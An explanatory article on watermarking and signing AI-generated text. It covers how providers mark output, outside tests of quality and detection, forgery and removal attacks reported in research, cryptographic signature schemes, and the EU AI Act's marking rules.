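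Some researchers try to make watermarks survive paraphrasing by marking whole sentences. The software generates several versions of the next sentence, converts the meaning of each into a list of numbers, and keeps one that falls in a region allowed by the key. A paraphrase with nearly the same meaning should fall in the same region. But a passage has far fewer sentences than tokens, so losing a few marks weakens the evidence more. If the key allows half of all meanings, ten unmarked sentences will all fall in allowed regions about once in 1,000 tries. If paraphrasing moves two of ten marked sentences out of those regions, eight remain, and unmarked text would do at least that well about once in 18 tries. Li considers marking meaning a promising direction, though Fan says it still faces many technical problems.

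### Where the watermarks are in use

Anthropic marks text from all its supported models, in every product and every country, and users can't turn the watermark off. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 supported models, including all versions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both versions of Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic has also added the watermark to older models, but on six of them (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) it may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k.

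Most people can't check a text for Claude's watermark. The detector is in a private preview for organizations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools, and for some companies that have to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access.

OpenAI announced on October 5 that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in the EU over the following weeks. Rijo reports that nothing changes by default outside the EU. Developers in any country can turn on the watermark for certain models in OpenAI's API. Only approved researchers and expert organizations can use the detector, which shows whether it found a watermark but nothing about the user or the prompt. Li argues that open access would help people remove watermarks, because they could keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer found one.

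Each provider has its own keys, so a text needs a separate check for each provider's watermark. A negative result from Claude's detector doesn't indicate whether ChatGPT wrote the text.

### An outside test of SynthID-Text

When Anthropic announced its watermark, many users objected that it would make Claude's writing, and especially its code, worse. Anthropic answered that it had seen no effect in internal tests. It also pointed to Google's comparison of user ratings for watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses, which found no significant difference. That comparison covered nearly 20 million responses, but Google ran it itself and published only the totals.

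Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University couldn't turn off Claude's watermark to make a comparison, so they ran their own test with the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two small open models, in the configuration that doesn't distort probabilities. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: once with the watermark, once without it from the same random seed, and once without it from a new seed. The third set showed how much ordinary answers vary by chance. The researchers did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

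They decided beforehand how small a difference would count as none. The limits were 5% in perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text, and 5 percentage points in the share of programs that passed their tests. They also required that a third model, comparing answers without being told which had a watermark, pick the watermarked ones between 45% and 55% of the time.

| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
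|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Win rate of marked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Marked programs that passed | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Watermarks found in 200 tokens of prose | 39% | 39% |
| Watermarks found in 400 tokens of prose | 59% | 56% |

The watermark changed the prose no more than a new random seed did. On code, Llama scored 3.1 points lower with the watermark, and the uncertainty range extended slightly past the 5-point limit, so a small loss is likely and a loss of more than 5 points can't quite be ruled out.

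The watermark's main problem in code was that it was nearly impossible to detect, rather than the effect on quality that users had worried about. Given a random marked program and a random unmarked one, the detector scored the marked one higher only 55% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Llama, when guessing would give 50%. For prose, the figures were 78% and 82%. At least a quarter of the programs came out exactly the same with and without the watermark, because the key never changed a token. The programs were also short, and fewer than one in 100 from Gemma reached 200 tokens.

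These detection rates are much lower than OpenAI's 80% and 95%, but that doesn't show that textGrain is better, because the models and texts were different and Nemecek and colleagues used the simple averaging detector. Companies' comparisons don't help much either. OpenAI found that textGrain did at least as well as the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text. Mistral then reported that its own method beat both textGrain and SynthID-Text, detecting 91–95% of watermarks in 256-token answers at a stricter false positive target of 0.1%.

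### What outsiders can't verify

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the lack of verification is a bigger problem than watermarking itself. Outsiders can test the published method, but they don't know which configuration Anthropic uses, how strong the mark is or what the detector's threshold is. Anthropic has said it doesn't apply the watermark where an exact output is required, but it hasn't published the cutoff or the share of text this leaves unmarked.

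The hardest claim to check is that the watermark can't identify users. A provider could give each customer a different key, then find out which customer generated a text by trying each key. A single text would look no different, and no outside experiment could rule this out. Anthropic says its watermark carries no information about users, and the published SynthID-Text method carries none either. Nemecek and colleagues want accredited auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys.

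They also call on companies to release matched texts with and without the watermark, and a detector that gives a score as well as a verdict. Since their paper appeared in September, OpenAI has met part of the first demand by letting developers switch its watermark on and off. Developers can compare the results to test OpenAI's claims about quality for the models that have this option. The option doesn't help with Claude or reveal anything about either company's keys.

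Outsiders could already test one of Anthropic's assurances, that it adds no hidden characters, by inspecting the text character by character. Nemecek and colleagues report that the assurance is true.

### What a positive result means

A positive result means that the model probably chose a good part of the words. Anthropic says its detector can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. The outcome depends on what the person asked for:

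| Task given to Claude | Likely watermark |
|---|---|
| Write a new text | Strong, if the text is long enough |
| Correct grammar and punctuation | Weak or undetectable |
| Rewrite a person's draft | Stronger the more Claude rewrites |
| Translate a person's text | Strong, since Claude chooses every word |
| Repeat a text exactly | Almost none, since there is nothing to choose |

A watermark is most likely to mislead when a text has been translated. If someone writes an article in Polish without any help and has Claude translate it, the English version will carry a watermark although all the ideas are the writer's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts. Conversely, if someone translates Claude's answer with a program that doesn't add a watermark,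 the translation won't have one, although Claude supplied all the content.

The last row of the table shows an advantage of watermarks over signed receipts, because a chatbot asked to repeat an invented quotation produces text with hardly any watermark. People can still forge watermarks in other ways.

How reliable a positive result is also depends on how many of the checked texts are marked. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens, of which 1,000 contain unedited ChatGPT text, and the detector performs as it did in OpenAI's editing test. It finds 920 of the marked essays and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so 91% of the flagged essays are marked. If the students had replaced a quarter of the words, it would find only 170 marked essays, and only 65% of the flagged essays would be marked. If only 100 students had used ChatGPT and all had edited the text this much, the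 detector would find 17 of them and wrongly flag 99 others.

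## Forged watermarks, and watermarks that contain signatures

Most false positives are accidents, but someone can cause one deliberately. The simplest way is to change a few words of a genuine watermarked text. The watermark usually survives, so the altered text still appears to come from the provider, even if the edit changed its meaning.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

The 200-token answer in the earlier example had 130 green tokens and a score of 4.2. Suppose each token's color depends on the token before it, and someone deletes the word "not" from the answer. The deletion removes one token and may change the color of the next, so at worst 128 of the remaining 199 tokens are green and the score is 4.0. Adding a 20-token insult, with half its tokens green by chance, has about the same effect. Both edited texts stay far above the detector's threshold of 2.33.

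Researchers call this piggyback spoofing. Pang et al. (2024) studied it and wrote that common design choices left watermarks "surprisingly susceptible" to both forgery and removal. *DualGuard* (2025) proposes a defense and notes that a provider cannot see what happens to a text after release, and that maliciously altered text can look much like a harmless paraphrase.

The attack resembles signature wrapping, because evidence that belongs to one text makes people trust another. But the watermark detector checks the same words that the reader sees, so the attack doesn't require hiding anything from a parser or exploiting faulty software. In XML, the defense was to pass on only the signed content. A watermark detector can't do this, because its evidence is a total over the whole text. It could highlight the green tokens, but half the tokens in the added insult would be green too.

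Edits to a watermarked text also gradually lower its score, which limits how much an attacker can rewrite, whereas a successful wrapping attack let the attacker replace the entire assertion.

### Watermarks that react to edits

One defense ties the watermark to the meaning of the text. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) reports that an early method of this kind made other forgeries harder but was weak against piggyback spoofing, because its measure of meaning often missed changes in meaning made by editing only a word or two. A later method trained the measure to detect such changes while disregarding harmless rewording.

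Feng and colleagues instead put two watermarks into the same tokens. In their tests, the robust one depended only on the preceding token, while the fragile one depended on all the text so far. Changing a word therefore spoils one or two scores of the robust mark, but every later score of the fragile mark. The detector combines the two results:

| Robust mark | Fragile mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
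| Found | Found | Intact |
| Found | Not found | Tampered |
| Not found | Found or not | No watermark |

In tests with two small models and two sets of prompts, this detected altered texts at a rate more than 66 percentage points higher than the best single watermark did, at a 1% false alarm rate.

Like a C2PA manifest, the method has trouble with honest edits and quotation. Correcting a spelling mistake can produce the verdict "tampered", and so can quoting only the second half of an answer, because the fragile mark depends on the missing first half. The method can also miss an edit near the end of a text, where few scores remain for the edit to disrupt. Only someone with the secret keys can run the check.

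### Imitating a watermark

A forger can also write a new text that carries the watermark. *RLSpoofer* (2026) describes two ways to do this, which it distinguishes from piggyback spoofing. The forger can query the detector repeatedly while writing, which is a reason to restrict access to it, or learn to imitate the watermark from a large number of the model's answers.

*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), by researchers at ETH Zurich, showed that an attacker with only ordinary access to the model could approximate the watermark's rules without the secret key that determined them. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported success rates of roughly 80% for forging watermarks and 85% for removing them.

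Those results were for green-list watermarks. Later that year the group studied how well SynthID-Text resists forgery, which nobody had done before. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) added SynthID-Text's features to a green-list watermark one at a time. They counted a forgery as successful only if GPT-4 rated the text as high quality and a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% identified it as watermarked.

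| Watermark | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Earlier green-list methods | Over 80% |
| Green list that depends on more preceding tokens | 15% |
| The same with SynthID-Text's tournament | 9% |
| Full SynthID-Text, which also skips repeated contexts | 4% |
| Full SynthID-Text, attacker with three times as many answers | 15% |
| The same attacker against the Bayesian detector | 5% |

SynthID-Text was therefore much harder to forge, though 4% of attempts still succeeded. The chance of forging a well-designed digital signature is negligible. The researchers also didn't adapt their existing attack to SynthID-Text, so a specialized one might succeed more often. They ran the tests on their own copy of Llama 2 with the published default settings, and the rates may differ for Gemini or Claude. *DITTO* (2025) later reported forging watermarks by training another model on a watermarked model's output,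 an approach the ETH tests had not ruled out.

In the same tests, SynthID-Text's watermark was harder to forge but easier to remove. Ordinary paraphrasing software removed it in over 90% of attempts, compared with 2% and 26% for two green-list methods. Much of the difference comes from the number of preceding tokens that each score depends on. Using more tokens makes a watermark harder to forge, because an attacker sees each combination less often and learns less about the key, but it also makes the watermark easier to remove, because each edit spoils more scores.

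Forgery can leave traces in the text, and *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that distinguishes forged from genuine watermarked text. In the paper's trial on 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text, the test worked well if the text was long enough. It could help a falsely accused provider. But the paper also notes that people can use the possibility of forgery to evade accountability. For example, a provider could dismiss a harmful answer that its model really wrote as a fake.

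### Hiding a signature in the words

With an ordinary watermark, the public has to trust the provider's detector. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, object that someone who wants to check a summary of their medical record may not want to send it to the provider, and that a provider accused in court shouldn't be the one to test the evidence. Publishing the watermark's secret key would let anyone check a text, but would also let anyone forge the watermark.

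Their solution is to hide a digital signature in the model's choice of words, so that people can check it with a public key. To produce the text, the software:

1. has the model write a short opening, $t$, in the normal way,
2. hashes the opening, signs the hash and adds error-correcting bits,
3. combines the result with a second hash of the opening, so that the bits look random,
4. has the model write the next few words, hashes them to a single bit and makes it try again if the bit is wrong,
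5. repeats step 4 until the text contains every bit.

The hidden bits are

$$c = H_2(t) \oplus \text{Encode}\big(\text{Sign}(H_1(t))\big),$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. About half of the attempts in step 4 produce the wrong bit, so the model writes roughly twice as much text as it keeps. To check the text, anyone can recompute the bits from the words, undo steps 3 and 2, and verify the signature on the opening.

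When the model has no real choice of words, the software can leave a wrong bit in place, because the error-correcting code can repair a small number of such errors (at most two in the implementation).

Changing a single token usually destroys the signature. The hash for each bit covers all the text since the opening, so the change scrambles about half of the later bits, far more than the error-correcting code can repair. A change in the opening is just as damaging, because the signature no longer matches it. Only a change in the last few words is likely to be harmless.

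The signature also needs a lot of text. Fairoze and colleagues hid 328 or 360 bits in each text, which took about 1,000 tokens at the most compact settings and about 2,000 at another. A long document can contain several signatures, and one intact signature is enough. But an excerpt is certain to contain one only if it is quoted unchanged and is about twice as long as a signature. A short answer such as the one about soup can't carry a signature.

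In return, a false positive is practically impossible, and checking took about a hundredth of a second. Mistral 7B generated the texts, and GPT-4 Turbo scored those with and without signatures about equally, though both scored poorly, averaging between 27 and 40 out of 100.

The proof guarantees only that any text that passes shares a passage as long as the opening, $t$, with something the provider issued. This opening can be very short, and in the tests it had 16 or 32 characters. Feng and colleagues criticize Bileve for a similar limitation. Its signature doesn't protect the words that carry it, because they come after the signed part.

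*DHMark* (2026) is a watermark that people can check offline, using public keys and records from a registry. It returns to statistical evidence. Anyone can compute a label for every possible token, and a text counts as marked if its labels match an authorized pattern noticeably more often than they would by chance.

### What counts as a forgery of a tolerant signature

The hidden signature in Fairoze and colleagues' scheme is hard to forge, but a single edit breaks it. A statistical watermark survives editing better but is easier to forge. Lin and colleagues try to combine the strengths of both, starting with more realistic assumptions about the forger.

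Earlier definitions required only that text written without knowledge of the keys should rarely trigger the detector. That protects people who have never seen a watermarked answer, but a forger can ask the model for thousands. Lin and colleagues note that it may not protect honest writers either, because watermarked text is becoming so common that it may influence how people write. They therefore assume an attacker who can request any number of answers and who either can use the detector freely or, in the public-key version, has the public key. Against this attacker, the detector must accept texts close to one of those answers (robustness) and no others (unforgeability). They also require recoverability, which means that when a text is close to an answer, the software must return the original wording, and everything it returns must have come from the provider.

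The check looks for a close passage anywhere in the text, so people can add their own words around it. As with an ordinary signature, an attacker could succeed by luck, but the chance is negligible.

*Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) had already presented a secret-key watermark as robust and unforgeable. Its detector identifies which passage of the received text contains the watermark, but doesn't recover the original wording.

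### Hashes that reveal whether two texts are close

To build such a scheme, Lin and colleagues first need a signature that tolerates small changes. An ordinary hash doesn't work because two nearly identical texts produce digests that look unrelated. An approximate fingerprint tolerates small changes, but image research cited by Lin and colleagues found it easy to make different-looking pictures with similar fingerprints.

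A property-preserving hash avoids both problems. It produces a short digest that hides most of the text but still allows software to compute one chosen fact about two texts. Here that fact is whether they are close:

$$\text{Eval}\big(h(y), h(\zeta)\big) = \Phi(y, \zeta).$$

The result must be correct even if an attacker knows the hash function and chooses both texts. Lin and colleagues measure closeness by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ.

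A small example shows how a digest can contain this information. Take a string of seven bits and assume that at most one of them will change. Write the position of every 1 as a binary number, and combine these numbers with exclusive or. The result is a digest of three bits:

| | String | Positions of the 1s | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1011001 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 001 |
| Received | 1011101 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 100 |

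Combining the two digests in the same way gives 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the bit that changed. The recipient flips that bit to get the original string. Three bits are therefore enough to recover all seven if the recipient already has a nearly correct copy.

If two bits had changed, the same procedure would produce a wrong string without warning. The signer can make this error detectable by including an ordinary hash of the original. The recipient corrects the string, hashes the result and rejects it if the two hashes differ. Lin and colleagues use the same approach with much stronger error-correcting codes. These codes may yield several possible originals, and the ordinary hash identifies the right one.

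The digest has to be longer to tolerate more changes, because it must contain enough information to locate them. If 1% of the bits can change, the digest must be at least 8% as long as the text. If 5% can change, the minimum is 29%, and known efficient codes require more.

Lin and colleagues also prove that every property-preserving hash for Hamming distance allows recovery, even if it outputs only yes or no. Starting from the received text, the software flips bits one after another until the result is just close enough to the original to pass. It then tests each bit by flipping it separately. Flipping a wrong bit brings the text closer to the original, so it still passes, while flipping a correct bit pushes it over the limit, so it fails. Together, these tests reveal every difference from the original.

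### From a tolerant signature to a watermark

To make a robust signature for a text $y$, the signer computes the digest and signs it in the ordinary way:

$$\sigma = \big(h(y),\ \text{Sign}(h(y))\big).$$

The recipient verifies the ordinary signature on $h(y)$, then uses $h(y)$ to test whether the received text is close to $y$. A forger would have to either forge an ordinary signature on a new digest, or reuse the genuine digest $h(y)$ with a text far from $y$ and exploit an error in the property-preserving hash.

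This signature still has to travel with the text. Lin and colleagues divide the model's answer into blocks of equal length and hide the signature on each block in the next:

```
Block 1               Block 2                Block 3
hides random bits     hides the signature    hides the signature
                      on block 1             on block 2
```

The hiding method also uses error correction, so it can recover the signature on block 1 even if someone has slightly changed block 2. With an ordinary signature in the same chain, changing one bit of block 1 would make the check fail.

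To pass the check, a text must contain two consecutive blocks in nearly their original form, but passing proves only that the first block is close to something the provider signed. The last block is always unproven in longer chains too. Checking at least three blocks together also proves that all but the last came from a single answer, in that order.

### Recovering what the model wrote

Suppose a model writes "take 15 mg" and someone changes it to "take 50 mg". In a long block, the change is small enough that the text still passes the watermark check. A detector that output only yes or no would seem to attribute the wrong dose to the provider. A recoverable watermark lets the reader retrieve the original block and see that the model wrote 15.

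Lin and colleagues want people to judge attribution for themselves. For example, an instructor might want to see which passages a student copied from a model before deciding whether the student broke the rules. Unlike C2PA's soft binding, their method works without a stored copy of the original. The reader needs only the altered text and the verification key, not the model or the prompt.

The benefit depends on software showing the recovered text beside the received one, not just a badge.

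Recovery could also reveal information people meant to remove. If someone replaced a patient's name with X's of the same length before publishing an answer, the check could restore the name, and in the public-key version anyone could do this.

### Limits of the robust scheme

Hamming distance counts only substitutions. If someone deletes a word, everything after it in the block shifts and no longer lines up with the original. The software tries every starting point, so it can still find the later blocks.

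| Change | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Replacing a few characters with others of the same length | Passes, and the original wording returns |
| Inserting or deleting a word | That block and the one before it lose their proof, but others still pass |
| Quoting two complete, consecutive blocks | Passes, and the first block returns |
| Quoting less than that | Fails |
| Adding text before or after the answer | The original part still passes |
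| Paraphrasing the whole text | Fails |

Deleting "not" from a long answer would therefore leave the rest with a valid watermark. The software could not restore the missing word, but it could show that the affected passage had no proof of origin. Lin and colleagues expect signatures that tolerate insertions and deletions to be achievable, but they haven't constructed one.

Their secret-key version tolerates changes to a fixed share of the bits in each block, always less than a quarter. It relies on standard hashes and signatures, and on the assumption that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard to solve. It also needs the model's output to be hard to predict, because the text has to match a hidden random-looking code in more than three quarters of its bits. If the model would set a bit to 1 with 90% probability, that bit matches the code only 60% of the time. Predictable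 text can therefore prevent the watermark from being detected, but it doesn't make forgery easier.

The public-key version tolerates much less. The permitted share of changed bits shrinks toward zero as the blocks get longer, at a rate of about

$$\frac{1}{\ell \log n},$$

where $n$ is the length of a block and $\ell$ is the number of bits of text needed to hide one bit. The start of every block must also remain exactly as the model wrote it. The security proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function, a common simplification in cryptography.

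Lin and colleagues present no implementation or experiments and don't recommend a block size. They treat text as a string of bits, so a practical version would have to ensure that the recipient reconstructs the same string, which Bileve failed to do. Fairoze and colleagues avoided the problem by working with characters.

Fairoze and colleagues needed about 1,000 tokens to hide a 328-bit signature, which allows a very rough estimate of the minimum length. A robust signature would also have to include an ordinary hash, typically 256 bits, and the information for correcting changes. At the same density, the signature and hash alone would take about 1,800 tokens per block. The check needs two blocks, so the shortest text it could verify would be around 3,600 tokens, or several pages.

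## What European rules ask of AI-generated text

Since August 2026, European law has required companies whose AI systems generate text to mark it. The mark only has to show that an AI generated or altered the text. It doesn't have to prove which words the model issued or whether someone has changed them since, so the law requires less than the signatures of Lin and colleagues provide.

### Article 50(2)

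Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. It also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU foreseeably use the output. Providers' methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

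The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the four requirements:

- Effective: the provider can detect its own marks, and people can use the result to tell its output from other content.
- Reliable: detection is accurate on unaltered output of every kind the system produces.
- Robust: detection stays accurate after common changes and deliberate attacks.
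- Interoperable: detection works across systems, whichever marks their providers use.

A provider doesn't have to adopt a method that is still experimental, but it can't use its own limited resources as an excuse. A mark isn't enough without a working detector. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

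The guidelines don't require providers to mark very short outputs, such as single words and captions, or source code, including its comments. Nemecek and colleagues found the SynthID-Text watermark nearly undetectable in code.

Article 50(2) took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law delayed it until December 2 for systems already on the market. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their watermarks between those dates.

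### The Code of Practice

The law doesn't prescribe a method. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the Code and published it on June 10. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate on July 8 and 9.

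Signing the Code is voluntary. If a company signs, the authorities mainly check whether it follows the Code. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the rules, and the Commission expects them to compare their own measures with the Code's.

Bontcheva and colleagues believe that no single method yet meets all four requirements for most content that people share online. The Code therefore normally requires two marks, digitally signed metadata and a watermark. For text, the requirements depend on its format and length:

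| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| PDF, Word or HTML file, at least 200 tokens | Required | Required |
| The same kinds of file, under 200 tokens | Required | Not required |
| Free-form text, at least 200 tokens | Not required | Required |
| Free-form text, under 200 tokens | Not required | Not required |

Free-form text is a raw sequence of characters, such as an answer in a chat window. The Code calls for only one mark on such text because it "cannot transport metadata". C2PA tries to embed metadata in it using invisible characters, but these are so easily lost that the Code is right not to depend on them.

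The rules for an answer depend on the format it is delivered in. A 500-token answer in a chat window needs only a watermark. If the chatbot exports it as a PDF, the file also needs a signed, time-stamped record that an AI generated it. Copying the text from the PDF into an email keeps the watermark but loses the record. It isn't always clear which rules apply, because the Code counts HTML files as containers for metadata but gives text shown on a website as an example of free-form text.

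The answer about freezing soup is far shorter than 200 tokens, so it needs no mark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this limit because current watermarks have "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the limit to fall. The Code sets no maximum error rate, which matters a lot for short texts. In the earlier green-list example, about 60 tokens were enough at a 1% false positive rate, but a rate of one in a million would require about 250.

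Signatories also have to test their marks against deliberate attacks and ordinary changes, including synonyms, look-alike letters, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. They must measure whether the detector detects marks that someone has altered to misrepresent where the text came from. But the Code sets no minimum score for these tests either, so OpenAI's detection rate of 17% after a quarter of the words had changed doesn't by itself show that the company broke the rules.

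Under the final Code, logging is optional, and a log alone isn't sufficient. A provider that keeps a log may record only the output, and must give users control over what it stores and for how long. According to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, an earlier draft let providers rely on logs or fingerprints where neither metadata nor watermarks worked reliably. The summary gave text as an example.

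### Access to the detectors

Signatories must offer their detectors for free, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. If the public may see a system's output, they must normally be able to use its detector. Detectors for watermarks in free-form text are an exception. Because their results may be misleading, a provider can limit access to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers until detection improves. The restricted detectors for Claude and ChatGPT fit this exception.

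In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects that most people can't reach the detectors meant to inform them. She argues that a provider could follow the law completely while the person reading the text learns nothing. The objection is serious because the guidelines require providers to make detection available to people who may see the content. But open access to detectors would also help people remove watermarks, as OpenAI's Li Xiang warned.

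Anyone who uses a detector can ask for a signed copy of the result, with a hash of the submitted text, the time and the detector's identity. The hash prevents people from attaching a positive result to a different text.

By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make it easier to check a text against several companies' watermarks. They can use a common interface, run a shared detector, or add a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use. A signpost would avoid a statistical problem. If someone runs ten independent detectors on an unmarked text, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance that at least one of them wrongly reports a watermark is

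$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

### Puccetti's comparison of five methods

The European Commission commissioned three studies to inform the Code, one on text and two on other media (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026). The text study, Puccetti's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), compares five groups of methods, including watermarks, signed metadata, logs and detection without any mark. In that last group, a program looks for traces that models leave in their writing.

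The remaining group, structural marking, changes the model itself. A developer can train the model partly on watermarked text, so that it learns to write with the watermark. In one experiment that Puccetti cites, watermarking 5% of the training data was enough. A developer can also add a small amount of random noise to the model's parameters. Structural marking is mainly useful for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Users can easily delete the code that adds an ordinary watermark, but they would have to retrain the model to remove a structural mark. The signal is weaker, though, so detection needs longer texts.

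Puccetti judges the methods by the four requirements of Article 50(2) and by accessibility, meaning how easily people can check a text and understand the result. He rates several properties in five steps. With 1 as the worst and 5 as the best, his ratings include:

| Method | Accuracy | Short texts | Resistance to editing | Resistance to imitation | Use across providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
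| Watermark | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Structural marking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Signed metadata | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Logging | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection without a mark | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The ratings are Puccetti's own judgments, based on published research. The rating of 4 for watermarks under imitation seems generous, since the ETH Zurich researchers forged some green-list watermarks in over 80% of attempts. The imitation column also covers only whether outsiders can learn to reproduce a mark, so it leaves out piggyback spoofing.

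He concludes that marks that survive editing are open to forgery and that unforgeable marks are easy to remove. No method meets every requirement, and he considers surviving editing and resisting forgery to be "inherently in opposition".

### Why two marks leave a gap

Puccetti finds that using both metadata and a watermark, as the Code requires for files, helps but doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can remove the metadata and then edit the watermarked text.

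Suppose a chatbot exports a long medical leaflet as a PDF with both marks. Someone copies the text into a new file, deletes the word "not" from a warning and publishes the result. The signature would have exposed the change, but it is gone. The watermark is still there, so a detector links the altered warning to the provider. The missing signature isn't suspicious, because honest copying removes it too:

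| Metadata | Watermark | Honest explanation | Dishonest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Found | The file is unchanged | None, if the key is safe |
| Invalid | Found | Someone corrected a typo | Someone changed the meaning |
| Missing | Found | Someone copied the text | Someone removed the record and changed the meaning |
| Missing | Not found | A person wrote the text | Someone paraphrased it to hide its origin |

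Using both marks is still better than using one, because a reader with the original file can verify every word and a reader with only a copy may still learn that a model was involved. But the two marks together can protect the provider from false attribution only if readers reject every text without a signature, which would mean rejecting nearly all honest copies.

A log could help with the third row, because the provider could compare the altered leaflet with the original. Puccetti gives logging the highest rating for resistance to editing, but warns that storing every answer would conflict with people's right under EU data protection law to have their data deleted.

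### Whether plain text belongs in the law

Constable and Hadley mention a limit to formats such as PDF and HTML. This limit would be reasonable because watermarks work poorly in short or edited text.

The law doesn't make this distinction. Article 50(2) refers to text, which the guidelines define broadly enough to include plain characters. A provider could still argue that marking plain text isn't technically feasible, but that is hard to maintain for long answers now that several large companies do it.

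Puccetti favors marking despite the weaknesses he describes. He recommends combining metadata and watermarks for general-purpose systems, and using metadata for sensitive documents such as medical reports. He questions how much weight to give the theoretical result that any watermark can be removed without harming the text, because watermarks resisted the proposed attack in a later experiment. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject the complaint that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Tests by Nemecek and colleagues support the experts' view, at least for prose.

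An imperfect watermark can also be useful for studying many texts at once. If a detector finds a share $d$ of marked texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, and it flags a share $r$ of a whole collection, then the share of marked texts is

$$x = \frac{r - f}{d - f}.$$

Suppose a researcher checks 10,000 online posts of 400 tokens each and the detector flags 8%. If nobody edited the posts, OpenAI's detection rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 1% would mean that about 8% came from the marked model. If people had changed a quarter of the words in every marked post, the detection rate would be 17% and the true share about 44%. The researcher could reasonably report 8% as a minimum, but couldn't tell with confidence which posts the model wrote.

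On balance, the Code's treatment of plain text is defensible if experts use the results for research or as one clue in an investigation. The results would be a poor basis for accusing a student or journalist.

### Text that a model only corrected

Article 50(2) exempts AI systems when they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. In January 2026, when he finished his study, Puccetti noted that nobody had defined assistive use. The guidelines have since given examples:

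| What the model does | Mark required? |
|---|---|
| Corrects grammar and spelling | No |
| Makes minor improvements to style | No |
| Translates a text | No |
| Summarizes a text | Yes |
| Rewrites a text, changing its style, structure and meaning | Yes |

A watermark can't follow these distinctions precisely. The law exempts both grammar corrections and translations, but the watermark is weak or absent after grammar corrections and strong in a translation by Claude. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the law required the text to be marked, let alone that the person who published it broke a rule.

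A separate rule, Article 50(4), covers visible labels. Organizations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that an AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish such an article without a label while the watermark remains in the text.

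### Guidelines and enforcement since August

The guidelines made the exemptions clearer, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with final authority. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated July 20, approved only their content. They were to apply once the Commission had formally adopted them in all EU languages.

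The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude, while national authorities supervise most others. Anyone can file a complaint. Because of the transition period, the authorities couldn't penalize older systems for unmarked output until December 2, but systems that came onto the market after August 2 had to comply from the start.
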